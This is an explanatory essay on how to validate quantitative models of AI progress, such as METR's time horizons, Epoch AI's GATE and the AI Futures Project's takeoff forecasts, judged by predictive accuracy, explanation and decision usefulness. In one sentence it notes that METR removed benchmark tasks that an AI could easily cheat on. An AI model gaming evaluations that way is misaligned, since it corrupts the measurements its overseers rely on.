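# How to validate models of AI progress: predictive accuracy, explanation and usefulness for decisions

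## The models and the three ways to judge them

Models of AI progress are quantitative forecasts of how fast AI will improve. The simplest fit a line to past measurements. More elaborate ones use equations to connect chips, researchers and software to the abilities of future AI systems. Research groups such as Epoch AI, the AI Futures Project and METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research, which tests AI systems) publish these models. In the RAND Corporation report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that such models increasingly shape expectations and investment. They also find that the field lacks both independent tests of its most influential models and forecasts whose outcomes are already known.

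Testing a model of AI progress can mean comparing its forecasts with what happened, checking whether it has the causes of progress right, or finding out whether people who use it make better decisions. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on another.

### What the models forecast

The forecasts concern computing power, AI capabilities, and takeoff speed. Some can be checked much sooner than others.

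Computing power is the easiest to count. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses the Nvidia H100, a chip that cost about 30,000 dollars and performs around $10^{15}$ operations a second. A training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take about 3,300 of these chips a year at full speed.

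Developers also find better algorithms, which reach the same performance with fewer operations. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency. If algorithms become twice as efficient over a year, a run of $10^{26}$ operations at the end of the year is equivalent to one of $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations at the start. Outsiders can check forecasts of raw compute within months by estimating chip sales and the size of training runs. The gain from better algorithms is much harder to estimate. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put it at about sixfold a year, but their estimates ranged from 1 to 50 times depending on which family of AI models they used.

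Capability has no natural unit, so researchers have had to construct one. METR's is the time horizon: the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that an AI completes at a set success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on tasks that ranged from one second to 30 hours. They then ran AI agents on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each agent's results:

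$$p_{\text{success}} = \sigma\big(k\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the time the task takes a person, $h$ is the agent's time horizon, and $k$ sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function, $\sigma$, is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals 0.5 at zero, so an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding at a task exactly as long as its horizon. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had one of 110 minutes. Horizons at an 80% success rate are four to six times shorter. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the AI takes, and an AI that succeeds at them typically finishes several times faster than a person would.

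A capability index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale. Individual benchmarks go out of date quickly because they no longer separate the best systems once those systems score near 100%. Ho and colleagues collected 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They assumed that each model has one capability number, that each benchmark has one difficulty number, and that the score depends on the gap between the two, with a score of 50% when they are equal. Because different models' sets of benchmarks overlap, the method can compare two models that never took the same benchmark. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies this method to continuously updated data and uses a different numerical scale.

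METR needs at least one to two weeks to measure a model, and Epoch AI's fit takes seconds once the scores are available. Researchers can therefore check forecasts of next year's time horizon or index value within weeks or months of a model's release, although METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from automating AI research to far exceeding human ability. Modellers usually express it as the time between milestones. The AI Futures Project starts from the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) defines this as an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, which is defined in roughly the same way but with research staff in place of software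 engineers. The end point is superintelligence, an AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

A forecast that the whole takeoff will last one year can't be checked until the year is over, which may be too late to help anyone. Some evidence arrives earlier. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the AI company Anthropic now makes progress at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration is due to AI. This is evidence about how takeoff begins, but takeoff models differ mostly on how much faster progress would become once human researchers no longer limit it.

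### Trend lines and structural models

Trend extrapolation means continuing a line or curve that fits past data. Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon of the best AI systems had doubled every 207 days since 2019, or roughly seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. They then asked when it would reach one working month, which they count as 167 hours. Getting from o3's 110 minutes to 167 hours takes about six and a half doublings. At 207 days each, that is 3.7 years, so counting from April 2025 gives the end of 2028. Kwa and colleagues' own central estimate is mid-2029, because they extend the fitted line and o3 is above that line. If they use only the systems of 2024 and 2025, which improved faster, half of the probability falls in 2027 or late 2026.

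A structural model computes progress from its inputs. A small example is METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), in which Thomas Kwa cut the 33 parameters of the AI Futures Project's model down to eight. It forecasts the share of AI research and development (R&D) tasks that AI can do, $f$, from two equations:

$$S' = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}\, S^{1-\beta} \qquad\qquad f = \sigma\big(v\,(\log CS - \log E)\big)$$

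The modeller supplies human labour $L$ and compute $C$ for every future year. $S$ is the efficiency of the software and $S'$ its rate of growth, so $CS$ is effective compute. The equations form a loop:

- When AI can do a share $f$ of the tasks, people concentrate on the rest, so each remaining task gets $1/(1-f)$ times as much labour. At 50% automation that is twice as much, and at 99% a hundred times.
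- Labour and compute together produce research. The exponent $\alpha$ shrinks the contribution of labour: with $\alpha$ at 0.25, a hundredfold gain in labour multiplies research output by only about 3.2.
- Research raises $S$, but $\beta$ makes each further proportional improvement harder to find.
- Higher effective compute raises $f$, which frees more labour. $E$ is the level at which AI can do half the tasks, and $v$ sets how readily gains in capability turn into automation.

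In Epoch AI's *GATE* model, investment buys effective compute, which automates work throughout the economy. Automation raises output, and part of that output goes back into AI. METR's small model does not include the economy.

Nobody knows the true values of $\beta$ or $v$, so Kwa gave each uncertain input a range and used a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation repeatedly draws a random value for every input, runs the equations forward, and records the year in which automation passes 99%. METR's charts show 40 such runs. The model's probability that automation will pass 99% before a given date is the share of runs in which it does. For example, if 10 out of 40 runs passed 99% before 2031, the probability would be 25%. The median, the date by which half the runs have passed 99%, falls in 2032.

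Distributions of this kind tend to have a long tail of later years, since progress can run decades late but cannot arrive before today. The most likely year is then earlier than the median. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues later added a note to *AI 2027* (2025), their scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, because readers had confused the most likely year with the median. At publication, 2027 was their most likely year, and their medians were somewhat later.

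The spread of dates is only as reliable as the input ranges behind it. Kwa describes his as "basically educated guesses", and the whole exercise took about 15 hours. Varying the inputs one at a time shows which guesses matter. A high $\beta$ of 0.9 moves the median to 2034, while the balance between labour and compute hardly affects it. Random sampling cannot reveal an error in the equations, because every run uses the same equations.

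Five structural models come up again and again in debates about AI timelines:

- **Bio Anchors**, Ajeya Cotra's report of 2020, estimates when developers will be able to train transformative AI, using the human brain as a guide to how much compute the training would take.
- **The Full Takeoff Model**, by Tom Davidson, estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them, given that AI speeds up its own development along the way.
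- **GATE** simulates what AI automation does to economic output, investment and work under assumptions that the user can change.
- **The AI 2027 timelines model** estimates when AI will match the best human programmers at the coding work of AI research, only faster and more cheaply.
- **The AI Futures Model**, its successor, estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive and how soon superintelligence will follow.

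### Verification and validation

Verification means checking that the code and published charts match the model's description. On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a penalty that keeps fitted values from becoming extreme. The mistake had affected its published time horizons. Smaller errors are easy to find with a calculator. Ho and colleagues convert the yearly growth of their index into a doubling time for the time horizon, which they give as about five months in the main text but about four in the footnote showing the calculation. Redoing the calculation gives 4.1 months. METR's note on its eight-parameter model gives a median of late 2032 near the top but mid-2032 further down.

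Validation means testing whether a model is good enough for a stated use. It needs evidence from outside the model, such as outcomes, experiments or the experience of people who relied on the forecasts. Verification, which means checking that the code implements the model correctly, has to come first. If a forecast fails and the code contains a bug, nobody can tell whether the theory was also wrong.

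### Three questions about one simple model

Take the plainest model available: the time horizon doubles every 207 days.

Predictive accuracy is how closely a model's forecasts match outcomes that were unknown when the forecasts were made. Kwa and colleagues' line passes close to the data from 2019 to 2025 because they fitted it to those data, so only later systems can test it. Starting from o3, the line reaches a horizon of 16 hours around January 2027. METR posted its warning about horizons above 16 hours on May 8, 2026, the day it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. The best systems therefore seem to have reached horizons of around 16 hours about eight months ahead of the line, although METR had enlarged its set of tasks in the meantime.

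Explanatory adequacy is how well a model's parts and their links match the causes of the outcome, so that the model still holds when conditions change. The line's only input is the calendar, so it can't explain why the doubling should continue. Kwa and colleagues discuss several things that could change the trend. Training AI systems specifically to act as agents and automating AI research would probably speed it up, while limits on compute growth could slow it down. If chip supply tightened in 2029, the line's forecast would stay the same. The forecast from METR's eight-parameter model would change, since compute is one of its inputs, but the change would be correct only if labour and compute combine as the equations assume. For a forecast one year ahead, a line may do just as well if conditions change little.

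A model's decision usefulness is how much better choices turn out when made with it than without it. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should rethink their longer timelines once AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own. Suppose that in mid-2025 an agency wanted a response plan ready by the time AI reached a two-week horizon, or 80 working hours, and that the plan would take 18 months to prepare. If the horizon doubled every 207 days, AI would reach two weeks in May 2028, and the agency could wait until November 2026 to start. If it doubled every 143 days, as Kwa and colleagues found for systems released in 2024, AI would reach two weeks in June 2027, and the agency would have to start in December 2025, almost a year earlier. An agency that meant to start at once under either forecast would gain nothing from the model, even if it proved accurate.

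The agency would also need to define "complete". If it wanted 80% reliability instead of 50%, each date on the slower trend would be 14 to 18 months later, a shift larger than the difference between the two doubling times. How much error is acceptable in a model depends on its intended use, a view philosophers of science call adequacy for purpose.

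## Stating the purpose before choosing the test

In *Industrial Dynamics* (1961), Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a model's validity has no useful meaning apart from a purpose. He simulated how companies order, produce and ship goods, and one of his models showed how a small change in retail sales could cause large swings in factory output. A manager who wants steadier production needs a model that reproduces these swings and shows which ordering rules reduce them, but it doesn't have to predict the month of the next slump.

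### Purpose, criteria and context

Ecologists argued about the same problem for decades. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, reviewed their debate and found that they agreed on almost nothing except that modellers should state what a model is for. Rykiel argues that before testing a model, the modeller must write down its purpose, the criteria it must meet, and the context in which it will operate.

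Ecologists seldom specified the criteria or the context. Rykiel argues that a promise to validate a model against data means little until the modeller states how close the match must be. As a first proposal, he suggests that the most important outputs should fall within the 95% confidence interval 75% of the time. The context includes all the modeller's assumptions. For example, someone modelling the vegetation on Mount Saint Helens might assume that the volcano won't erupt. Tests in years without an eruption could then validate the model for such years, but not for regrowth after an eruption.

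Someone who wanted to test the 207-day trend in time horizons could specify it like this:

- **Purpose:** forecast the 50% time horizon of the best public AI system one year ahead.
- **Criterion:** come within a factor of two in at least three years out of four.
- **Context:** METR keeps the same set of tasks, and training compute grows at roughly its recent rate.

A factor of two is one doubling, so the forecast can be up to 207 days early or late and still meet the criterion. METR has already changed the context once by enlarging its set of tasks.

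According to Rykiel, when a model fails a test, the modeller can refit its parameters, change its structure, restrict it to conditions in which it passes, or declare it invalid. If the model is restricted, its earlier successes still count. For example, a trend line that fails for horizons above 16 hours may still be good enough for shorter ones.

### Adequacy and accuracy

In *Model Evaluation*, the philosopher Wendy Parker (2020) distinguishes two senses in which a model can be adequate for a purpose. It is adequate in a single instance if using it achieves the goal on that occasion, and adequate for a type of use if using it in that way is very likely to achieve the goal. Her example of the second is a storm-surge model that forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center use to predict reliably, up to 48 hours ahead, whether the sea will rise above hazardous levels. One correct forecast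 shows that a model was adequate in that instance, but it is weak evidence of the reliability that most people who consult a model of AI progress want.

In Parker's view, a model's adequacy depends on the user, the method, the circumstances and the goal, as well as on how well the model matches its target. Very accurate equations can fail to explain anything if they are too complex for the user to see what drives the result. A sound forecasting model can fail because one of its simplifications magnifies common errors in the starting data, but it might succeed with a better way of estimating those data.

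Accuracy and adequacy also call for different tests. An evaluator can check a model's accuracy one part at a time, but adequacy is harder to check that way because errors in different parts can cancel. Suppose a model overstates growth in the number of chips by a factor of 1.3 and understates gains from better algorithms by the same factor. Its forecast of effective compute, the product of the two, will be right. The model is adequate for forecasting effective compute as long as the errors keep cancelling, but not for deciding how many chips to order.

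A less detailed model is sometimes the better tool. Parker describes a study by Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues, who modelled the water system of the Rhine delta to compare policies through the end of this century. Their programme gave them five years to explore many courses of action, so they needed a model that ran quickly and that stakeholders could follow. They could not test its long-range projections directly, because at most one of their climate scenarios will happen. Instead, they checked whether one component put past lake levels on the correct side of the thresholds at which serious damage begins. They also checked whether the model responded plausibly to changes such as altered dikes. Modellers of AI takeoff cannot test their long-range projections directly either.

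### Prediction as the only test

In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), the economist Milton Friedman argued that the test of a theory is whether its predictions agree with experience, and that unrealistic assumptions are no objection to it. He gave the example of a tree whose leaves grow as if each leaf sought the most sunlight. Leaves don't actually seek sunlight, but the rule predicts where they will be dense. By this standard, the 207-day line needs no account of why horizons double, as long as its predictions remain accurate.

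An advantage of Friedman's standard is that a modeller can't defend a failed forecast by saying the equations are plausible. Rykiel accepts part of Friedman's argument. He writes that good predictions do not require correct mechanisms, and he credits the ecologist Hal Caswell with the observation that the same model can succeed as a predictor but fail as a theory.

Friedman's standard is less helpful when someone intervenes. If a gardener turns a potted tree around, the rule about sunlight predicts dense leaves on the newly sunny side, but leaves that have already grown can't move there. The rule worked because conditions had stayed the same while the tree grew. A government considering a limit on chip exports faces the same problem, because it wants to know what will happen after it changes the conditions. Its prediction can also be tested, as Friedman could point out, but the government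 has to decide before it can see the result, and a model's past accuracy under unchanged conditions is poor evidence that it will be accurate under new ones.

### Why nobody can prove a model true

Naomi Oreskes, Kristin Shrader-Frechette and Kenneth Belitz, worried about overconfidence, argued in a 1994 *Science* paper on earth science models that nobody can prove a model of an open system true. An open system is one that outside influences can always disturb and whose inputs nobody fully knows. A good match with data isn't proof, because a different model might have produced the same output, or two errors might have cancelled out. They objected to the words "verification" and "validation" because these suggest that a model has been shown to be true. In their view, observations can only partially confirm a model.

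AI development is an open system in this sense, because its pace depends on investors, wars and export rules as well as on algorithms. Rykiel grants that no test can prove a model true, but he denies that validation has to mean such proof. In his technical sense, validation shows only that a model met a stated standard under stated conditions. He also points out that dictionaries treat "confirm" and "validate" as synonyms, so switching words would not prevent misunderstanding.

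Parker thinks that Oreskes and her co-authors conceded too much by allowing that data can confirm a model. Modellers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false, so there is little point in asking whether the whole model is true. Worse, people who believe that data have confirmed a model may then trust its other outputs. For example, if the Automated Coder arrives when the AI Futures Model forecasts, that will support using the model to forecast when similar AI milestones will arrive. It will be much weaker evidence for the model's takeoff forecast, which depends on parts of the model that the Automated Coder's arrival would hardly test. Parker would have evaluators test the narrower hypothesis that the model is adequate for a particular purpose.

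### When leaving out a real cause improves the forecast

All this would matter less if the model with the correct causes always made the best forecasts. Modellers could then aim for the truth and get accuracy as well. The statistician Galit Shmueli explained why they can't count on this in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2010). The expected squared error of a forecast has three parts:

$$\text{expected squared error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{estimation variance}$$

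Noise is the randomness that no model can remove. Bias is the error that comes from using the wrong equation. Estimation variance comes from estimating the equation's numbers from limited data, since a different sample would have given different numbers. Including a real cause reduces the bias but adds another number to estimate, which increases the variance. If the variance rises by more than the squared bias falls, the correct model forecasts worse than the incorrect one.

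Take an outcome with a noise variance of 1. One of its causes, $x$, has a variance of 1, is independent of everything else in the model, and has a true effect of 0.2. A modeller who leaves out $x$ adds $0.2^2 \times 1 = 0.04$ to the expected squared error. A modeller who includes it must estimate its effect from $n$ observations, which adds about $1/n$. The two costs are equal when $n$ is 25:

| Observations | Added error if the model omits $x$ | Added error if the model estimates $x$ |
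|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 | about 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.04 | about 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.04 | about 0.01 |

So below roughly 25 observations, the model that omits a real cause makes better forecasts. Models of AI progress are often fitted to fewer. For example, an annual series that starts in 2019 will have only eight by the end of 2026.

When causes move together, the simpler model predicts better up to a larger sample size. If $x$ has a correlation of 0.9 with another variable in the model, that variable captures most of the effect of $x$, and omitting $x$ adds only $0.04 \times (1 - 0.9^2) = 0.0076$ to the squared prediction error. The simpler model now predicts better with up to about 130 observations. Spending, chips and research staff have all grown together in AI, so forecasters can often drop one of them with little loss of accuracy. But if the correlation ended and the two variables became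 independent, omitting $x$ would add almost ten times as much error, about 0.07. Estimating both effects from the old data would not help much, because data in which two causes always moved together contain little information about which one mattered.

Now suppose that a government wants to know what would happen if it cut $x$ by three units. The outcome would in fact fall by 0.6. The simpler model leaves out $x$, so it implies that the cut would do nothing. The larger model, fitted to ten observations, can estimate the effect, but with a standard error of about 0.95. Choosing the model that forecasts best would mean choosing the simpler one and discarding the one variable that the government can control. A forecaster with the same ten observations should drop $x$, but the government should keep it and look for better evidence about its effect, perhaps from experiments.

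### Can "fit for purpose" excuse any failure?

Judging models by their adequacy for purpose could make them impossible to refute, because after a forecast fails, its maker can claim that the model was only meant as an illustration.

Rykiel's order of work prevents this if the modeller publishes the purpose and criteria before the outcome is known. Parker, however, allows evaluators to fall back on an easier purpose. The philosopher Joel Katzav objected that evaluators can rarely tell whether a climate model is adequate for predicting long-term change to within a given margin, and proposed asking only whether its results are real possibilities. Parker replies that finding out what might happen is itself a purpose, and that a model can be adequate for it even if nobody can show that the model is adequate for predicting what will happen.

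Such a retreat to a new purpose is fair if the modeller still reports the first failure and sets a new test that the model could also fail. But it limits what the model can be used for. An agency that needs to know how many chips will be available in 2028, for example, can't use a model that only shows which quantities are possible.

A second difficulty is that a model's users may have a different purpose from its makers. Readers of *AI 2027*, for example, mistook its most likely year for a median. On Parker's account, a model's adequacy depends partly on who is using it, so the maker's stated purpose can't settle whether the model is adequate for everyone. A minister who treats a scenario as a deadline is using it for a new purpose, which needs a new test. The maker can't run every such test in advance, so some of the responsibility falls on the minister. But a maker who knows that readers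 commonly misuse a result can warn them or present it less prominently.

### GATE and the growth rate for 2027

Both problems arise in Epoch AI's GATE model, in which automation pays for further investment in AI. An imaginary planner decides how much the world invests and consumes. By default, the planner knows exactly how automation will proceed and maximises the lifetime welfare of a representative household.

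With the default settings, the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. According to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026), the International Monetary Fund expects 3.4% for that year, after 3.1% in 2026 and 3.5% in 2025.

Nobody seems to defend GATE's figure of 23% growth in 2027 as a forecast. In the model's documentation, Epoch AI describes the outputs as conditional forecasts, which depend on the model's equations and settings, rather than its own forecasts. It also describes the numbers as much less reliable than the general patterns. In *AI and explosive growth redux*, Potlogea and Ho (2025), who both worked on GATE, consider such growth extremely unlikely. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance at about one in a thousand when they discussed the model on their podcast.

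#### What the disclaimer covers

A conditional forecast fails only if its conditions hold and the predicted result doesn't follow. GATE's forecast of high growth depends on enormous investment. Potlogea and Ho report that the model's optimal investment in AI for 2025 was 25 trillion dollars, or 24% of world output. Epoch AI sets the model's starting point using an estimate that the major AI companies spent about 200 billion dollars in 2024, so the optimal figure is about 125 times as large. If the world economy grows by 3.4% in 2027, that won't show what 25 trillion dollars of investment would have done.

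But GATE calculates investment instead of taking it as a condition from the user. The figure was badly wrong in the first year if it is a prediction of what people will invest, but low actual investment does not refute it if it is a recommendation. Potlogea and Ho lean towards the second reading and conclude that the world may be investing too little in AI. They also looked for reasons why investors might hold back. Accounting for companies' inability to capture all the benefits of their research barely changed the figure. Adding uncertainty about how much AI can automate lowered it to about 15% of world output, which is still almost 80 times what the companies spent in 2024. Potlogea and Ho leave the rest of the gap unexplained and acknowledge that the model may be wrong in ways that investors can see.

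The disclaimer therefore means that the 23% should not be scored as Epoch AI's forecast, but the conclusions people draw from the model still need testing. Potlogea and Ho argue from their simulations that rapid growth is more plausible than they had thought, and that confident scepticism is hard to justify. These are claims about the real economy, and they are only as strong as the evidence that GATE has the main causes right. *GATE* also says that users can calibrate their expectations about investment, growth and the timing of automation. Anyone who does so is using the model to predict and should compare its figures with actual growth.

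#### The tests that remain

A fairer comparison would use actual investment as the model's input, but GATE's planner sets investment itself. Benzell and Fradkin (2025), in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, report that Benzell advised one of GATE's developers to let users choose the saving rate, because he found the planner's decisions unrealistic. If users could also set the share of savings that goes to AI, they could enter actual spending for 2025 and 2026 and see what growth the model produced. Growth of 10% would show a fault in the links between investment, automation and output. Growth near 3% would be harder to interpret, because GATE leaves out technological progress unrelated to AI, which contributes to growth in the real economy.

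Evaluators could also test one link at a time, such as the link between automation and growth. In the default simulation, growth can exceed 20% once AI can do 30% of economically useful tasks. Potlogea and Ho added three obstacles: research benefits that companies can't capture, uncertain investors, and workers who can't move to other tasks. Growth was then 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks. These are strong claims about growth at a given level of automation, and economists could check them before full automation if they could agree on how to measure the share of tasks AI can do.

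The size of the effect depends on how badly the remaining tasks hold up the rest. GATE represents this with a single number, $\rho$, which is negative and by default equals −0.65. Lower values mean worse bottlenecks. Suppose that AI can do a share $f$ of tasks, that the supply of AI workers is unlimited, and that people move to the other tasks. It follows from GATE's equation for labour that the economy's effective workforce can grow by at most a factor of

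$$(1-f)^{\frac{1}{\rho}-1}$$

With 30% of tasks automated, the limit is about 2.5 at the default value of $\rho$ and 1.7 if $\rho$ is −2. Potlogea and Ho found that even much stronger bottlenecks usually did not prevent a large acceleration within five years. In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub was less sure that the pattern is robust. He noted that people and AI will probably complement each other in different ways as AI improves, whereas $\rho$ never changes. Modelling that change would make him much more confident in GATE's predictions.

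Market prices might provide evidence sooner. GATE has no wages or interest rates, and its developers would like to add them because prices reflect what people expect. If investors expected rapid growth, interest rates might rise years before it arrived, so adding prices to GATE would produce predictions that economists could check early.

Epoch AI recommends using GATE to explore scenarios, but it can fail at that too. Benzell chose the most pessimistic settings the online version accepted and still got 10% growth in 2030. He objected that such a tool should allow for a future without a takeoff. The developers assume that every task becomes automatable with enough compute and innovation, so GATE is better suited to exploring how an economy might respond to automation than whether extensive automation will happen.

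The reviewers valued the model as an aid to discussion. Golub thought that writing down the equations gave economists "a starting point to argue about". Fradkin saw it as a bridge between technologists and economists, and Benzell agreed. GATE seems to serve that purpose already, since the reviewers criticized particular equations and parameters. It is not adequate for predicting growth over the next few years, and Epoch AI's *Epoch impact report 2025* describes calibration with real-world data as future work. It is still unclear whether GATE is good evidence that AI will greatly accelerate growth, because nobody has yet tested the links in the model that produce the acceleration.

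### Four uses and their tests

The same model of chips and AI progress may need different tests depending on who uses it. A company planning its chip supply needs a forecast of how many chips it will need, because new chip factories take about two years to build and it must often commit before it knows. If its contracts let it raise or lower orders by 25%, it can tolerate a forecast that is wrong by that much, regardless of why the forecast works.

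To estimate the effect of an export control, an official needs to compare how many chips a country would obtain with and without it. Suppose a model predicts 10 million chips without the control and 7 million with it, and the true figures are 8 million and 5.6 million. Both predictions are 25% too high, but the predicted reduction of 30% is correct. A model that correctly predicted 8 million chips without the control could be much worse at estimating the reduction if it ignored chips smuggled in despite the control.

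For a safety trigger, the direction of the error matters most. A developer might need six months to prepare safeguards against a dangerous capability and start when a model forecasts that the capability is nine months away. If the capability arrives three months earlier than forecast, the safeguards are ready just in time. If it arrives five months early, they are two months late. If it arrives five months after the forecast date, the developer has only prepared sooner than necessary.

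Someone exploring scenarios can accept dates that are wrong by years, but they need a range wide enough to include the futures that matter. The thresholds in the table are examples, and real users would set their own based on how serious the consequences of their mistakes would be.

| Use | Leading standard | Tolerable error | What would count as failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning chip supply two years ahead | Predictive accuracy | Up to 25% in either direction, in at least three forecasts out of four | Larger errors more often than that, or forecasts no better than a simple trend line |
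| Estimating the effect of an export control | Explanatory adequacy | Large errors in the totals, but an error in the estimated effect too small to change the decision | The wrong direction of effect, or a missing response such as smuggling that would reverse the decision |
| Setting a safety trigger | Decision usefulness | Up to three months if the capability arrives early, and considerably more if it arrives late | Safeguards that are not ready in time, or so many false alarms that staff ignore the trigger |
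| Exploring scenarios | Explanatory adequacy, though only enough to show that each scenario is possible | Years in the dates and large errors in the quantities | No settings that produce a plausible future such as slow progress, or results that come from numerical errors |

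## Checking what the data measure

Every test of a model compares it with data, so faults in the data carry over into the test. At the end of 2025, METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 was 138 minutes. A month later the estimate was 214 minutes, although GPT-5 itself had not changed. A forecaster who had predicted 210 minutes would have been about 50% too high by the earlier estimate and almost exactly right by the later one.

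An evaluator should therefore ask four questions about the data before testing the model:

1. What does the number count?
2. Who measured or estimated it, and how?
3. Did the scale stay the same throughout the period?
4. How many independent sources are there?

The order matters because spotting a change of scale requires knowing how the scale works, and two sources can confirm each other only if they measure the same thing.

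### How METR builds the time horizon

The time horizon counts human working time. METR fits its logistic curve to each AI agent's results separately, so adding a new system leaves the older horizons alone. In an analysis of its modelling assumptions, METR (2026) gives the horizon at any success rate $p$ as

$$t_p = h\left(\frac{1}{p} - 1\right)^{1/k}$$

As before, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $k$ is the steepness of the curve. At 80%, the term in brackets is ¼, so if $k$ is 1, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon. Both horizons come from the same fitted curve, so the 80% figure is not a separate measurement.

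To get a confidence interval, METR repeatedly resamples task families, tasks within them and attempts at each task at random, and refits the curve each time. The interval shows how much the horizon depends on which tasks METR used. It does not cover systematic errors in the human times.

Such errors are most likely for long tasks. METR's current set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. If METR overestimated the human time for every task by 30%, every horizon would be 30% too long and the doubling time would still be right. If it overestimated only the long tasks, recent systems would seem better than they are, and the trend would look too fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting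 harder to measure.

### What version 1.1 changed

In January 2026, METR replaced its original measurements with Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 (METR, 2026). METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because a description was confusing, the scoring had errors or an AI could easily cheat. It also moved from its own testing software, Vivaria, to Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute developed.

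METR re-estimated 14 of its 33 systems. It left out the others because they were no longer available, needed too much adaptation or had been far from the frontier when they came out. Some of the changes were large:

| System | Version 1.0 (minutes) | Version 1.1 (minutes) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 60 | +7% |
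| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The estimated horizons fell for older systems and rose for newer ones, which made the trend steeper. For systems released since 2023, the doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. This 21% reduction means about 26% more doublings a year, though METR describes it as 20% faster progress. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but that trend still uses the version 1.0 horizons for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so it combines measurements on two different scales.

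Switching from version 1.0 to version 1.1 brings the forecast date for a horizon of one working month forward by six months, with no new information about any later system. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, the trend since 2023 reaches that horizon in March 2028 under version 1.0 and in September 2027 under version 1.1.

Most of the change came from the tasks and from random variation between runs. On the old tasks, switching to Inspect lowered o3's horizon from 94 to 78 minutes. On the new tasks, the two programs gave almost the same result, 116 and 119 minutes.

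The new doubling time is just inside the old confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. METR points out that this is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval allows for an entirely new set of tasks, while the two versions share many tasks. It thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. In that case, both doubling times could be correct measurements of slightly different quantities.

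The revision soon affected forecasts. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) switched to version 1.1. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. They had other reasons too, including strong results from new systems, and they do not say how much of the shift came from the revision. A modeller can measure the revision's effect by rerunning the old forecast and changing only the measurements.

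### An audit of the forecasting record

The independent researcher Fabricio Costa planned to forecast AI milestones from public data, but concluded that the data could not support that forecast. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the evidence available on August 12, 2026. He selected 62 AI systems and 12 benchmark versions, and recorded 144 dated events such as releases, results and corrections.

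A model that predicts time horizons from training compute needs both numbers for the same systems. Costa's counts show how rarely both exist:

| Systems in the audit | With a compute estimate | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Closed, with a METR horizon | 7 | 19 |
| Closed, without a METR horizon | 1 | 0 |
| Open-weight, without a METR horizon | 35 | 0 |

Developers of open-weight systems usually disclose enough to estimate compute, but METR's horizons in the sample are all for closed systems, and none of the closed systems from 2026 has a compute estimate. A modeller can fit a line to the remaining seven points, but can't tell from it which changes lengthened the horizons, because algorithms, data and testing methods changed along with compute. The modeller also can't treat the missing estimates as random, because developers choose what to disclose.

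Costa also tested whether the two METR versions differ only by a constant factor. If they did, both would give the same doubling time, and a line relating the logarithms of the new horizons to those of the old would have a slope of 1. For the seven systems he compared, the slope was 1.206 (95% confidence interval 1.021 to 1.390), so two systems one doubling apart on the old scale are about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one. Dividing the old doubling time of 165 days by 1.206 gives 137 days, close to METR's new figure of 131 days.

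Seven systems are too few to detect a small change of scale. Costa calculates that the comparison had an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differed from 1 by about 0.25. METR would have needed about 31 systems measured on both versions to detect a difference of 0.1.

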